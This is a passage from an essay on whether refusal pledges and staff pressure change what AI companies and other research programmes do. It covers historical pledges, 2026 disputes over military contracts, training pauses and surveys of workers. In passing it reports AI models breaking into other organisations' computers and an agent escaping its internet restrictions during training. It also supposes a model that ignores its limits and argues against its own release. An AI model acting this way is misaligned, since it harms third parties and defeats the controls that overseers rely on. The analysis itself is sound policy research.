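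The organisers also had a political aim, which didn't depend on depriving the programme of researchers. In an early version of the text, quoted by Physics Today, they wrote that SDI's "political acceptance" depended crucially on individual scientists taking part. In a talk printed in Forum on Physics and Society (1986), the MIT physicist Vera Kistiakowsky explained the worry that if many academics took the money, SDI officials would present this to Congress as strong support from the universities. A refusal could deny them that argument even if somebody else did the research. John Kogut, a physicist at Illinois who helped to design the campaign, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'*) that slower growth would give Congress time to reconsider.

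Congress did give the programme much less than Reagan asked for. The figures below come from *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*, an official table of missile-defence budgets:

| Fiscal year | Requested (billions) | Appropriated (billions) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.8 | $1.4 | 22% |
| 1986 | $3.7 | $2.8 | 24% |
| 1987 | $4.8 | $3.2 | 33% |
| 1988 | $5.2 | $3.6 | 31% |
| 1989 | $4.5 | $3.7 | 18% |
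| 1990 | $4.6 | $4.0 | 13% |

The boycott can't explain the 1985 cut, because Congress settled that budget before anybody had signed. The cuts deepened in the two budgets after the signatures were announced in May 1986. If the boycott caused all of that change, which is a generous assumption, it cost the programme about $400 million a year. That would be a real achievement for a few thousand academics. Physics Today reported that SDI's director had said a $1 billion cut in 1987 would have a "major, major impact" on the programme. But the programme's budget kept growing until 1990.

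Many other things could have caused the deeper cuts. Reagan's requests rose quickly, so there was more to trim. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun* listed cost, arms control and doubts about feasibility as the main issues, and reported that more than 1,600 scientists from government and industrial laboratories had petitioned lawmakers to slow the spending. Many of the signers worked on SDI, so they may have been more persuasive than professors who had never wanted SDI funding. In 1987 the American Physical Society concluded that the technologies were decades from being ready. Science for the People (1988) ran an article subtitled "How scientists are stopping SDI", but the pledge's effect is very hard to separate from that of everything else scientists were doing to stop the program.

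The programme outlasted the boycott and the Cold War. It had cost more than $30 billion by the end of fiscal 1993, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. In May of that year the defence secretary declared "the end of the Star Wars era" and turned the programme towards defence against shorter-range missiles. The United States never built Reagan's shield, but the physicists had predicted that it wouldn't work, and if they were right, it would have failed even without a boycott.

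Even some opponents of SDI disliked the campaign. Jack Ruina was deeply worried about the programme, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues. Such pressure makes a shared pledge effective, but it can be unfair to someone who honestly disagrees.

### "Never Again"

The second case began after Donald Trump's election in November 2016, when many technology workers feared that his administration would ask their employers to help with a registry of Muslims. Leigh Honeywell, then a security manager at the software company Slack, began organising a pledge after a meeting with worried colleagues, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Fortune (2016) reported that the pledge appeared in December, the day before technology executives were due to meet Trump.

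Signers refused to help create databases that the US government could use "to target individuals based on race, religion, or national origin", as quoted in P2P Foundation's *Never Again Campaign*. They also promised to press their employers to collect less of this data and destroy the riskiest existing datasets. The pledge's refusal to "facilitate mass deportations" was much vaguer. An engineer would recognise an order to build a list of Muslims, but it is harder to say whether maintaining an immigration agency's payroll software facilitates deportations.

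About 60 people had signed the pledge when it was published, and nearly 3,000 had signed by the time it closed. They included engineers, designers and business executives, and volunteers verified the signatures, according to neveragain.tech's *About the pledge organizers*. The American technology industry employs millions of people, so the signers were well under 1% of those who could have built the kind of database they refused to build.

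No federal registry of Muslims is known to have appeared in Trump's first term. The pledge may have contributed, since any company considering a bid would have known that some of its staff might refuse the work and talk to the press. But there are simpler explanations. The administration may never have seriously planned a registry, in which case the signers never had to refuse to build one. Also, within weeks of the pledge's launch, the outgoing Obama administration scrapped the rules of an earlier scheme for registering visitors from mostly Muslim countries.

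The signers' small share of the workforce also gave them less leverage than it would have in a strike, because the work needed so few people. Building a database of names and religions takes no rare skill, and the government needed only one willing contractor. Linux Magazine's *Taking a stand for ethical tech* observed at the time that the real test would be how many people kept their pledge. Volunteers wrote *Accountability guides* to help signers plan for that, with questions about their employer's products, legal policies and leadership. The questions were sensible because an engineer may see only a small piece of a project and not realise what it is for.

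### The pledge against lethal autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is the closest of the four to AI companies, and some of its signers ran an AI company. It calls on governments to pass laws against weapons that select and attack people without human intervention. Signers also personally promise that they will "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. Earlier open letters had only asked the United Nations to act.

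In *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018), the organisers define a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, target and kill a person without anybody making the final decision. This excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. It also seems to exclude software that picks a target and waits for an officer to approve it, even if the officer approves every target within seconds. The pledge was therefore fairly clear about which weapons it covered, but these were only a small part of military AI, and the word "support" was very vague.

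More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge by its launch in July 2018, and the total later passed 5,000. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its co-founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed as individuals, as did Elon Musk, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*. Nobody has a good count of the people able to build autonomous weapons, so the share who signed is unknown. It was probably small among those most likely to build them, because the pledge was open to anyone, including members of parliament, and few arms manufacturers had reason to sign.

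The pledge did not prevent the weapons from being developed, and by November 2021 the Future of Life Institute was itself warning that militaries had started to use them. There is no evidence on whether the pledge delayed the weapons or reduced their number. Governments and arms companies had their own engineers, and talks at the United Nations had not produced a ban.

On 4 February 2025 Google put a different kind of pressure on the pledge by removing a ban on weapons and some kinds of surveillance from its AI principles. The new version promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons*. Google had published the original principles in 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. Hassabis had said in 2015 that the terms on which Google bought DeepMind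 prevented military use of its technology, according to The Verge.

Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, wrote the blog post that explained the change. Fortune (2025) quotes their argument that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. They also said the technology had evolved since 2018.

Hassabis may still have kept his promise, which was to have nothing to do with weapons that kill without a human decision. Google could drop its wider ban without building any such weapons. For instance, it could sell software that recommends targets to a military officer, and every signer at the company could say they had kept their word. Someone who reads "support" in the pledge broadly might disagree, because the old principles had also kept Google away from work that could lead towards autonomous weapons.

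The episode is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to make AI companies safer by having their leaders sign pledges. The Challenger case suggested that a pledge matters most when the signer has the power to approve or refuse. Hassabis had much of that power, and his pledge did not stop him from defending the removal of a broader protection. A personal pledge can set a minimum standard for the signer, but it doesn't oblige them to defend stricter rules.

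The pledge deserves little credit for the original ban either. The privacy group EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) traces the 2018 principles to the protest over Maven. Google could later reverse them without asking the protesters.

### The halt on mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance, and most existing antibiotics probably wouldn't work on it.

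In December 2024, 38 researchers set out this danger in the journal *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. They recommended "that research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted" and that funders refuse to support it, as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The researchers were stating their own intentions as well as calling on others to act, but they did not sign a pledge. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, came closest to making a personal promise. She had been working towards a mirror cell but changed course the year before, according to Common Dreams. "We're not going to do it," she said, as ZME Science reports.

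A far larger share of the workforce agreed than in the other cases. Adamala said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. In Think Global Health, members of the group write that, as far as they know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. Both statements come from people who led the effort, and they would not know about a laboratory that kept its work secret. But in a field this small, they would probably know about most open projects.

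So the work stopped, which didn't happen in any of the other cases, but the promise may not have been the cause. Adamala's group first looked for mistakes in the argument that mirror life was dangerous, and grew more worried as they failed to find any. Someone convinced that an experiment could kill millions of people doesn't need a pledge to give it up. The researchers' appeal to funders may also have stopped the work, because a biologist who changes their mind about stopping can't do much of the work without a grant.

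Researchers also sacrificed little by giving up efforts to create mirror life. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that the ability to create it was probably at least a decade away, so nobody had to abandon a nearly finished organism. The researchers didn't have to leave the field either. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* recommends that work on individual mirror molecules continue, because they could make useful drugs and don't directly enable anyone to create mirror bacteria.

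The halt on creating mirror cells may not last. Research on mirror proteins and ordinary synthetic cells will make them easier to build, even if nobody is aiming for that, and an agreement among current researchers doesn't bind people who enter the field later. Nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the risks, and many felt that self-regulation was not enough.

### Why the outcomes differed

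The four cases differ in how easily others could do the work, how clearly the signers defined what they were refusing, how close the work was to a usable product, and how much money was involved.

| Case | Could others do the work? | How clear was the forbidden act? | How close was a product? | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDI boycott | Yes, with about ten proposals for each one funded | Very clear | The full shield was decades away, if possible at all | About $3 billion a year, mostly outside universities |
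| "Never Again" | Yes, one contractor would have been enough | Clear for a registry, vague for deportations | Ordinary technology could do it | Possible government contracts |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes, arms makers and militaries had their own staff | Fairly clear, but narrow | In military use by 2021 | Large defence budgets |
| Mirror life | Hardly anyone, for now | Very clear | At least a decade away | Research grants, and no product to sell |

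Clear wording can't have been enough to stop the work, because the SDI pledge was very clear and the SDI office still had ten proposals for every one it could fund. Distance from a product wasn't enough either, since Reagan's missile shield was even further off than a mirror bacterium. The mirror-life case stands out because almost everyone able to do the work agreed to stop and nobody was offering them much money to continue. Four cases are too few to show which of these two factors mattered more, especially since fields with little money tend to have few researchers. The comparison also leaves out pledges that drew so little notice that nobody recorded their outcomes.

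Mirror life is a weaker precedent for AI researchers collectively stopping work than some advocates believe, mainly because biologists could give up one organism and keep the rest of their field. AI developers can't separate out the dangerous part of their work as easily. The training that makes a model better at finding faults in its owner's software also makes it better at breaking into other people's. A promise to stop making models more capable would cover much of a frontier company's business.

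The biologists also had little to gain by cheating. A country that created a mirror bacterium would endanger everyone, including its own people, and would have nothing to sell. AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each company's managers can tell themselves that they will handle the risks better than their rivals. AI researchers also disagree much more about the danger than the mirror-life group did. Many who take it seriously believe the benefits are worth the risk, or that their own work makes things safer. Those who do want to stop seldom choose their own projects, unlike Adamala, who ran her own laboratory.

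A pledge about AI would resemble the mirror-life halt more closely if it covered a specific method that no company yet depends on. For example, researchers could promise not to develop training methods that hide a model's reasoning from the people who check it, while continuing nearly all their other work. The best time to ask for this pledge would be before such a method works well, because once one company shows that it makes models cheaper or more capable, signers at every other company will face pressure to copy it.

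## What staff at AI companies have demanded and what the companies did

Staff at AI companies have mostly signed letters or resigned rather than made pledges, so their actions provide only indirect evidence of what a refusal pledge might achieve. The evidence is also observational. Protests tend to start when a company is already in trouble, so a company that changes course after one might have done so anyway.

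### Google gives up a military contract

In April 2018 Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology", according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reports that more than 3,100 employees signed. Google's parent company employed about 85,000 people at the time, so fewer than 4% had signed.

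The signers did not promise to refuse any work or to leave. About a dozen Google employees did resign in protest, according to a report by the technology site Gizmodo cited in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018).

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Pentagon contract when it expired the following year. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google made the decision hoping to head off a rebellion.

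This is the clearest case of staff changing an AI company's conduct. Google backed down within about two months, and it probably would not have done so if nobody inside had objected. But staff also had the public support of more than 700 academics, and Google needs to recruit from universities.

The signers got only part of what they wanted. Google let the contract expire. The AI principles it published that year ruled out weapons but not other military work, and it weakened them in 2025. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, so the protest probably affected who built the software more than whether it was built.

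### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

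The board could not have replaced the more than 90% of staff who threatened to leave. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered everyone a job. Investors also wanted Altman back, and employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares at a high price, which they could hardly do if the company collapsed.

The signers threatened to stop working for a particular board and would have gone on building similar models at Microsoft, so this was not a safety pledge. The board held the formal authority to restrain the company, so the episode shows that staff can use their leverage to weaken oversight as well as strengthen it. A similar threat over safety would be harder to organise, because no rival is likely to offer 700 people the same pay to build AI more slowly.

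### Military contracts in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Chief executive Dario Amodei refused, although the company risked losing a $200 million contract. Staff at Google and OpenAI then published a letter urging their own leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in resisting the same demands. The News' *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions* counted more than 200 early signers, far below 1% of the two companies' combined workforce.

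The signers wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies, and that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". Granovetter's model of collective action centres on the same problem, and a public letter is a sensible way to deal with it. But the signers did not say what they would do if their leaders agreed to the Pentagon's terms, so executives learned what these employees wanted but not whether any of them would refuse to work.

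OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). At OpenAI, the deal provoked dissent among staff, a customer boycott and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

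That was a real concession, though customers may deserve as much credit for it as employees. Its value is hard to judge. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. But OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

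Google's staff achieved less. When news of a similar deal leaked in April, nearly 600 employees signed a letter against it, later rising to about 1,000. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. According to Bullock, the contract requires Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

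Google's parent company had grown to about 190,000 employees by then, so the signers were roughly 0.5% of the workforce, compared with almost 4% in the Maven protest. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, blamed the smaller share on layoffs and on the company closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know that the deal or the letter existed.

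Google also had more to lose in 2026 than in 2018, when agreeing to its staff's demands meant giving up one contract. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the Pentagon ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and Google could have expected similar treatment. Most of Google's large competitors had already accepted the terms, so a refusal by Google would have done little to limit what the military could do with AI. Even a protest as large as the one in 2018 might therefore have failed.

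### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the same week that Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands, Anthropic weakened one of its best-known safety commitments. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

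No open letter or other organised protest by Anthropic's staff appears to have followed. Many employees may have agreed with the change, since a pause by one company does little good if equally careless rivals overtake it. Others may not have wanted to criticise their leaders publicly during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Some probably objected in private. Anthropic staff were later found to have been sharing grave worries in group chats closed to outsiders, so their public silence is weak evidence that they approved.

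A refusal pledge could have mattered here. Several hundred researchers could have promised in advance to stop work on new models if Anthropic abandoned its commitment, and executives would then have had to take that into account. Without such a promise, the company could weaken its policy with few consequences.

### A petition that everyone could support

*Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for tools to pace AI development, appeared on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The signers argued that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone.

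The signatures came disproportionately from Anthropic. Mowshowitz, writing as Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count that Andrew Trask made on the day of publication:

| Company | Signers | Employees listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. Some other counts of OpenAI's staff are less than half as large, and using them would more than double its share. The Google figure must leave out most of the company's employees, and including them all would put it far below 1%.

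The petition's signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders. The petition is a poor test of whether staff can influence their employers, because many of the people who run these companies signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within about a day, but neither had to change anything, since the request was to the government.

The modest request helped attract signatures. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Danny Sawyer of Google, who signed, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic during a crisis (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to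 pace automated research*). The number of signatures therefore doesn't measure how many researchers would stop work if enough others did.

The petition may have been more useful for what employees learned about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A researcher at OpenAI could now see that hundreds of people at Anthropic shared at least some of the researcher's concerns. Anyone who later tries to organise a conditional pledge across companies has a public list of people to approach.

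### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026 Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic in protest, and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times, in a report first published by The New York Times, quotes an Anthropic employee's reaction in a group chat: "It's what we've all been saying."

Others soon said similar things in public. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down. Six people told reporters that staff were urging top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. A former OpenAI employee announced a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

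This looks much like one of Granovetter's cascades. It also partly answers Hirschman's worry about critics leaving, because Coxon's exit from Anthropic seems to have made the people who stayed more willing to speak. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) notes that several colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns while still working at the company. But employees give up much less by speaking out than by refusing to work, so the cascade might have stopped much sooner if each person had needed to resign.

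Executives responded within days. Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but Amodei may have begun his 3,800-word essay before the resignation. Coxon said that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had increased his concern, and executives could have changed their position because of the same attack even if he had stayed. Altman's offer depended on rivals slowing down too, so OpenAI could keep training at full speed without breaking its word if they didn't.

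### The training pauses

OpenAI's first pause came before Coxon resigned. In August the company said it had taken a two-week break from some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access.

That month OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. This is some of the best evidence from 2026 that objections by staff can affect a release. But the researchers were reporting a problem with the model, which is different from protesting a military contract. The halt also did not keep OpenAI's next models from customers for long. Mowshowitz notes that the company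 had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. Amodei wrote that it had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said the company needed time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it).

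Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that a six-week training delay is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Amodei also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

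UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were doing the same. The company had also begun to train sensitive models on isolated groups of computers. These changes are more impressive than another statement of concern because they directly affect engineering practice and because reassigning engineers is expensive.

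Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough for it to resume. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including a new version of its Claude Fable model on 9 November, and continued smaller research projects.

The delay is probably real, though. Anthropic had mentioned it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, and false statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* notes that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections had made AI legislation more likely. Anthropic had chosen to delay before the elections, so the results can't have caused the decision, although they may have influenced how Amodei presented it.

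It is less clear whether staff caused the delay. Amodei called it proactive and denied that an incident, or a credible fear of one, had prompted it. He had certainly heard from worried employees, but he had also been worried himself for years.

The delay was also much less than some staff wanted. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that some thought the companies should stop training new models. Anthropic chose a limited delay, largely to protect a valuable asset from theft. This fits the pattern in the chemical industry, where voluntary promises seemed to work best when they also served the company's interests.

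### Who changed OpenAI's policy

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting AI regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently supported an Illinois transparency bill and, very late in the process, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, had also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had publicly criticised.

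The employees plausibly have leverage because top researchers are scarce, and some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation if they want to keep these researchers.

Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei describing a similar effect on hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates do. Amodei benefits from this story, and Zvi worries that candidates may name a safety practice mainly to please Anthropic. Still, candidates who honestly give their reasons put pressure on careless employers without having to resign.

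OpenAI gives a different account. A spokesperson said the company debated a lot internally, but that its policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its technology and how fast that technology was advancing.

Both accounts could be true, because executives mostly learn what a model can do from the researchers who test it. If an evaluator finds that a model ignores its limits and persistently argues for delaying the release, OpenAI could truthfully say that the evidence drove its decision, even if the evaluator's persistence also helped change it.

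The security incidents are a bigger problem for the employees' claim, because they could have caused both the protests and the changes in policy. Suppose that after a serious incident, staff protest 80% of the time, and the company pauses training 60% of the time whether or not they protest. If neither happens without an incident, 80% of pauses will follow a protest, so someone who studied only the pauses could wrongly conclude that protests work. A fairer test would compare incidents with and without protests. In this example, the company would pause after 60% of each.

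The order of events at OpenAI suggests that the incidents were the main cause of the pauses. The day after the petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Zvi wrote that Altman had already described a partial halt on a podcast, so the petition can hardly have caused that halt. The September pause came directly after an agent had bypassed its restrictions.

Staff pressure better explains Brockman's decision about the donation. Some of his own researchers had openly complained about his funding of a political group, and nothing OpenAI learned about its models' abilities obviously required him to stop. But the public had also become more hostile to AI companies by then, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to this. They expected some regulation and wanted to influence its content. OpenAI might have supported the state bills for that reason alone.

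The military contracts give a rough idea of what staff could achieve without an incident. Google's employees failed, while OpenAI's, helped by angry customers, got an apology and a promise to renegotiate. Executives were much more willing to move towards what staff wanted in the summer and autumn, when the companies' own models repeatedly broke into other organisations' computers.

The incidents probably made some response necessary, and staff probably made it faster or more substantial, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. OpenAI also sets limits on dissent, as it did when it dismissed three safety employees on 1 October.

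Comparing companies doesn't show whether a worried workforce makes a company more cautious. Anthropic had the highest share of petition signers and announced a delay of at least six weeks, but it has long attracted people who worry about AI, including its chief executive. The company's existing concern about AI could explain both the signatures and the delay.

### What happens after a company promises

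A protest can win a promise from a company and still change very little. The companies' voluntary commitments to the White House are a useful comparison. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 tests, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find weaknesses. They then searched for public evidence that each of 16 companies had passed each test by the end of 2024.

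The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Scores for protecting model weights averaged only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence, but the companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. A company with a high score might have done the same things without making any commitment. The study therefore can't show whether the commitments worked.

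It is hard for outsiders to tell whether AI companies kept their promises to the White House, because the wording was often too vague to judge compliance and nobody had set up a system for checking. Staff who win a promise from their employer could face the same problem, although they have the advantage of working inside the company.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. By December, Zvi judged that the companies had let evaluators in and were doing some good things, but had not given them all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. With less access, evaluators may miss things that employees would notice.

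A change in engineering practice is the best sign of success, because a statement makes a company's models safer only if people act on it. The table shows what followed each event, whether or not the event caused it.

| Event | Changes in statements | Changes in policy | Changes in engineering practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven letter, 2018 | Google published AI principles | Google declined to renew the contract and banned work on weapons until 2025 | Google's work on Maven was due to end in 2019, but other contractors continued |
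| Threat to leave OpenAI, November 2023 | None on safety | The board reinstated Altman, and most of its members left | None known |
| Letter on military use, February 2026 | Altman apologised for OpenAI's deal | OpenAI and Google accepted "any lawful purpose", and OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts | None known that signers wanted |
| Anthropic drops its pause promise, February 2026 | No organised staff protest known | The weaker policy stayed in force | None known |
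| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | None clearly due to it | None clearly due to it |
| OpenAI's security incidents, July to September 2026 | OpenAI disclosed the incidents | OpenAI adopted stricter safety requirements and supported state bills | OpenAI paused some training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Amodei and Altman supported a slower pace | Both companies promised access for outside evaluators | Evaluators got in, with less access than promised |
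| Anthropic's delay, announced November 2026 | Amodei called for new laws | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for some research | Anthropic postponed pretraining, moved engineers to safety work and isolated sensitive training |

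## What staff say they would do, and what it costs them

The 2026 letters can't show how many AI staff would keep a promise to refuse work or report a hazard. Researchers could ask staff, but have rarely done so at the companies that matter most.

### What staff tell researchers

A survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, comes close to addressing this question. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers who responded had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% feared losing equity. Yet 72% said they would support a pause in work on AI capabilities. If every respondent answered both questions, more than half must support a pause and also have kept quiet at work.

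These figures deserve little weight. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so the 82% would include somebody who let an exaggerated sales claim pass. It would also include somebody who had raised nine concerns but kept quiet about one other. "AI workers" can include people whose jobs have little to do with frontier developers. The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how the agency found its respondents and how many people did not respond.

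The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, designed a more careful survey with Coventry University. AIWI invites any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to answer questions about barriers to speaking up and how their company evaluates concerns. Respondents don't have to name their employer, but the survey includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, to catch impostors. AIWI doesn't appear to have published any results yet. Because respondents are volunteers, the results may overrepresent employees with grievances, who have more reason to take part.

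Larger surveys cover AI researchers in general and are mostly about their beliefs. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. The research group AI Impacts got 1,489 replies to a survey from December 2024. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe harm was 10%. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

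SMARTmania also describes filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. It found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, but said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced it. His answer shows why employees' level of worry is a poor guide to whether they would refuse work.

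Others want to act but can't. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* reports on interviews with engineers in technology, finance, chip-making and research organisations. The engineers readily recognised ethical risks and described safeguards they wanted to add, but many lacked the authority or support to add them. A conduct pledge would do little for these engineers because they already want to act.

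In March 2024, TIME covered a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI for the US State Department. Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 people, including staff at leading AI companies. Some of those staff privately feared that competition was pushing safety aside. The report relied on interviews rather than a survey, so it can't show how common this fear was.

There is even less evidence on whether staff trust their company's internal channels. Companies' answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) were not very informative. xAI said it had a policy that it kept private, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI chose not to answer. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. A secretive company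 could have a good channel, but outsiders have no way to check that it works.

### Why fewer people act than say they will

In their 2006 meta-analysis *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that changed what people intended to do. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour by only 0.36. If a campaign makes AI staff much more willing to refuse dangerous work, a reasonable first guess is that their conduct will change about half as much as their intentions.

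Webb and Sheeran compared average changes between groups and did not count how many individuals kept to a plan, so their result does not imply that half of the people who say they would refuse will do so. Many of the experiments also concerned health habits such as exercise. People skip exercise because they are tired or forget, whereas an engineer who refuses an order could lose their job, so the gap between intention and action may well be wider at an AI company.

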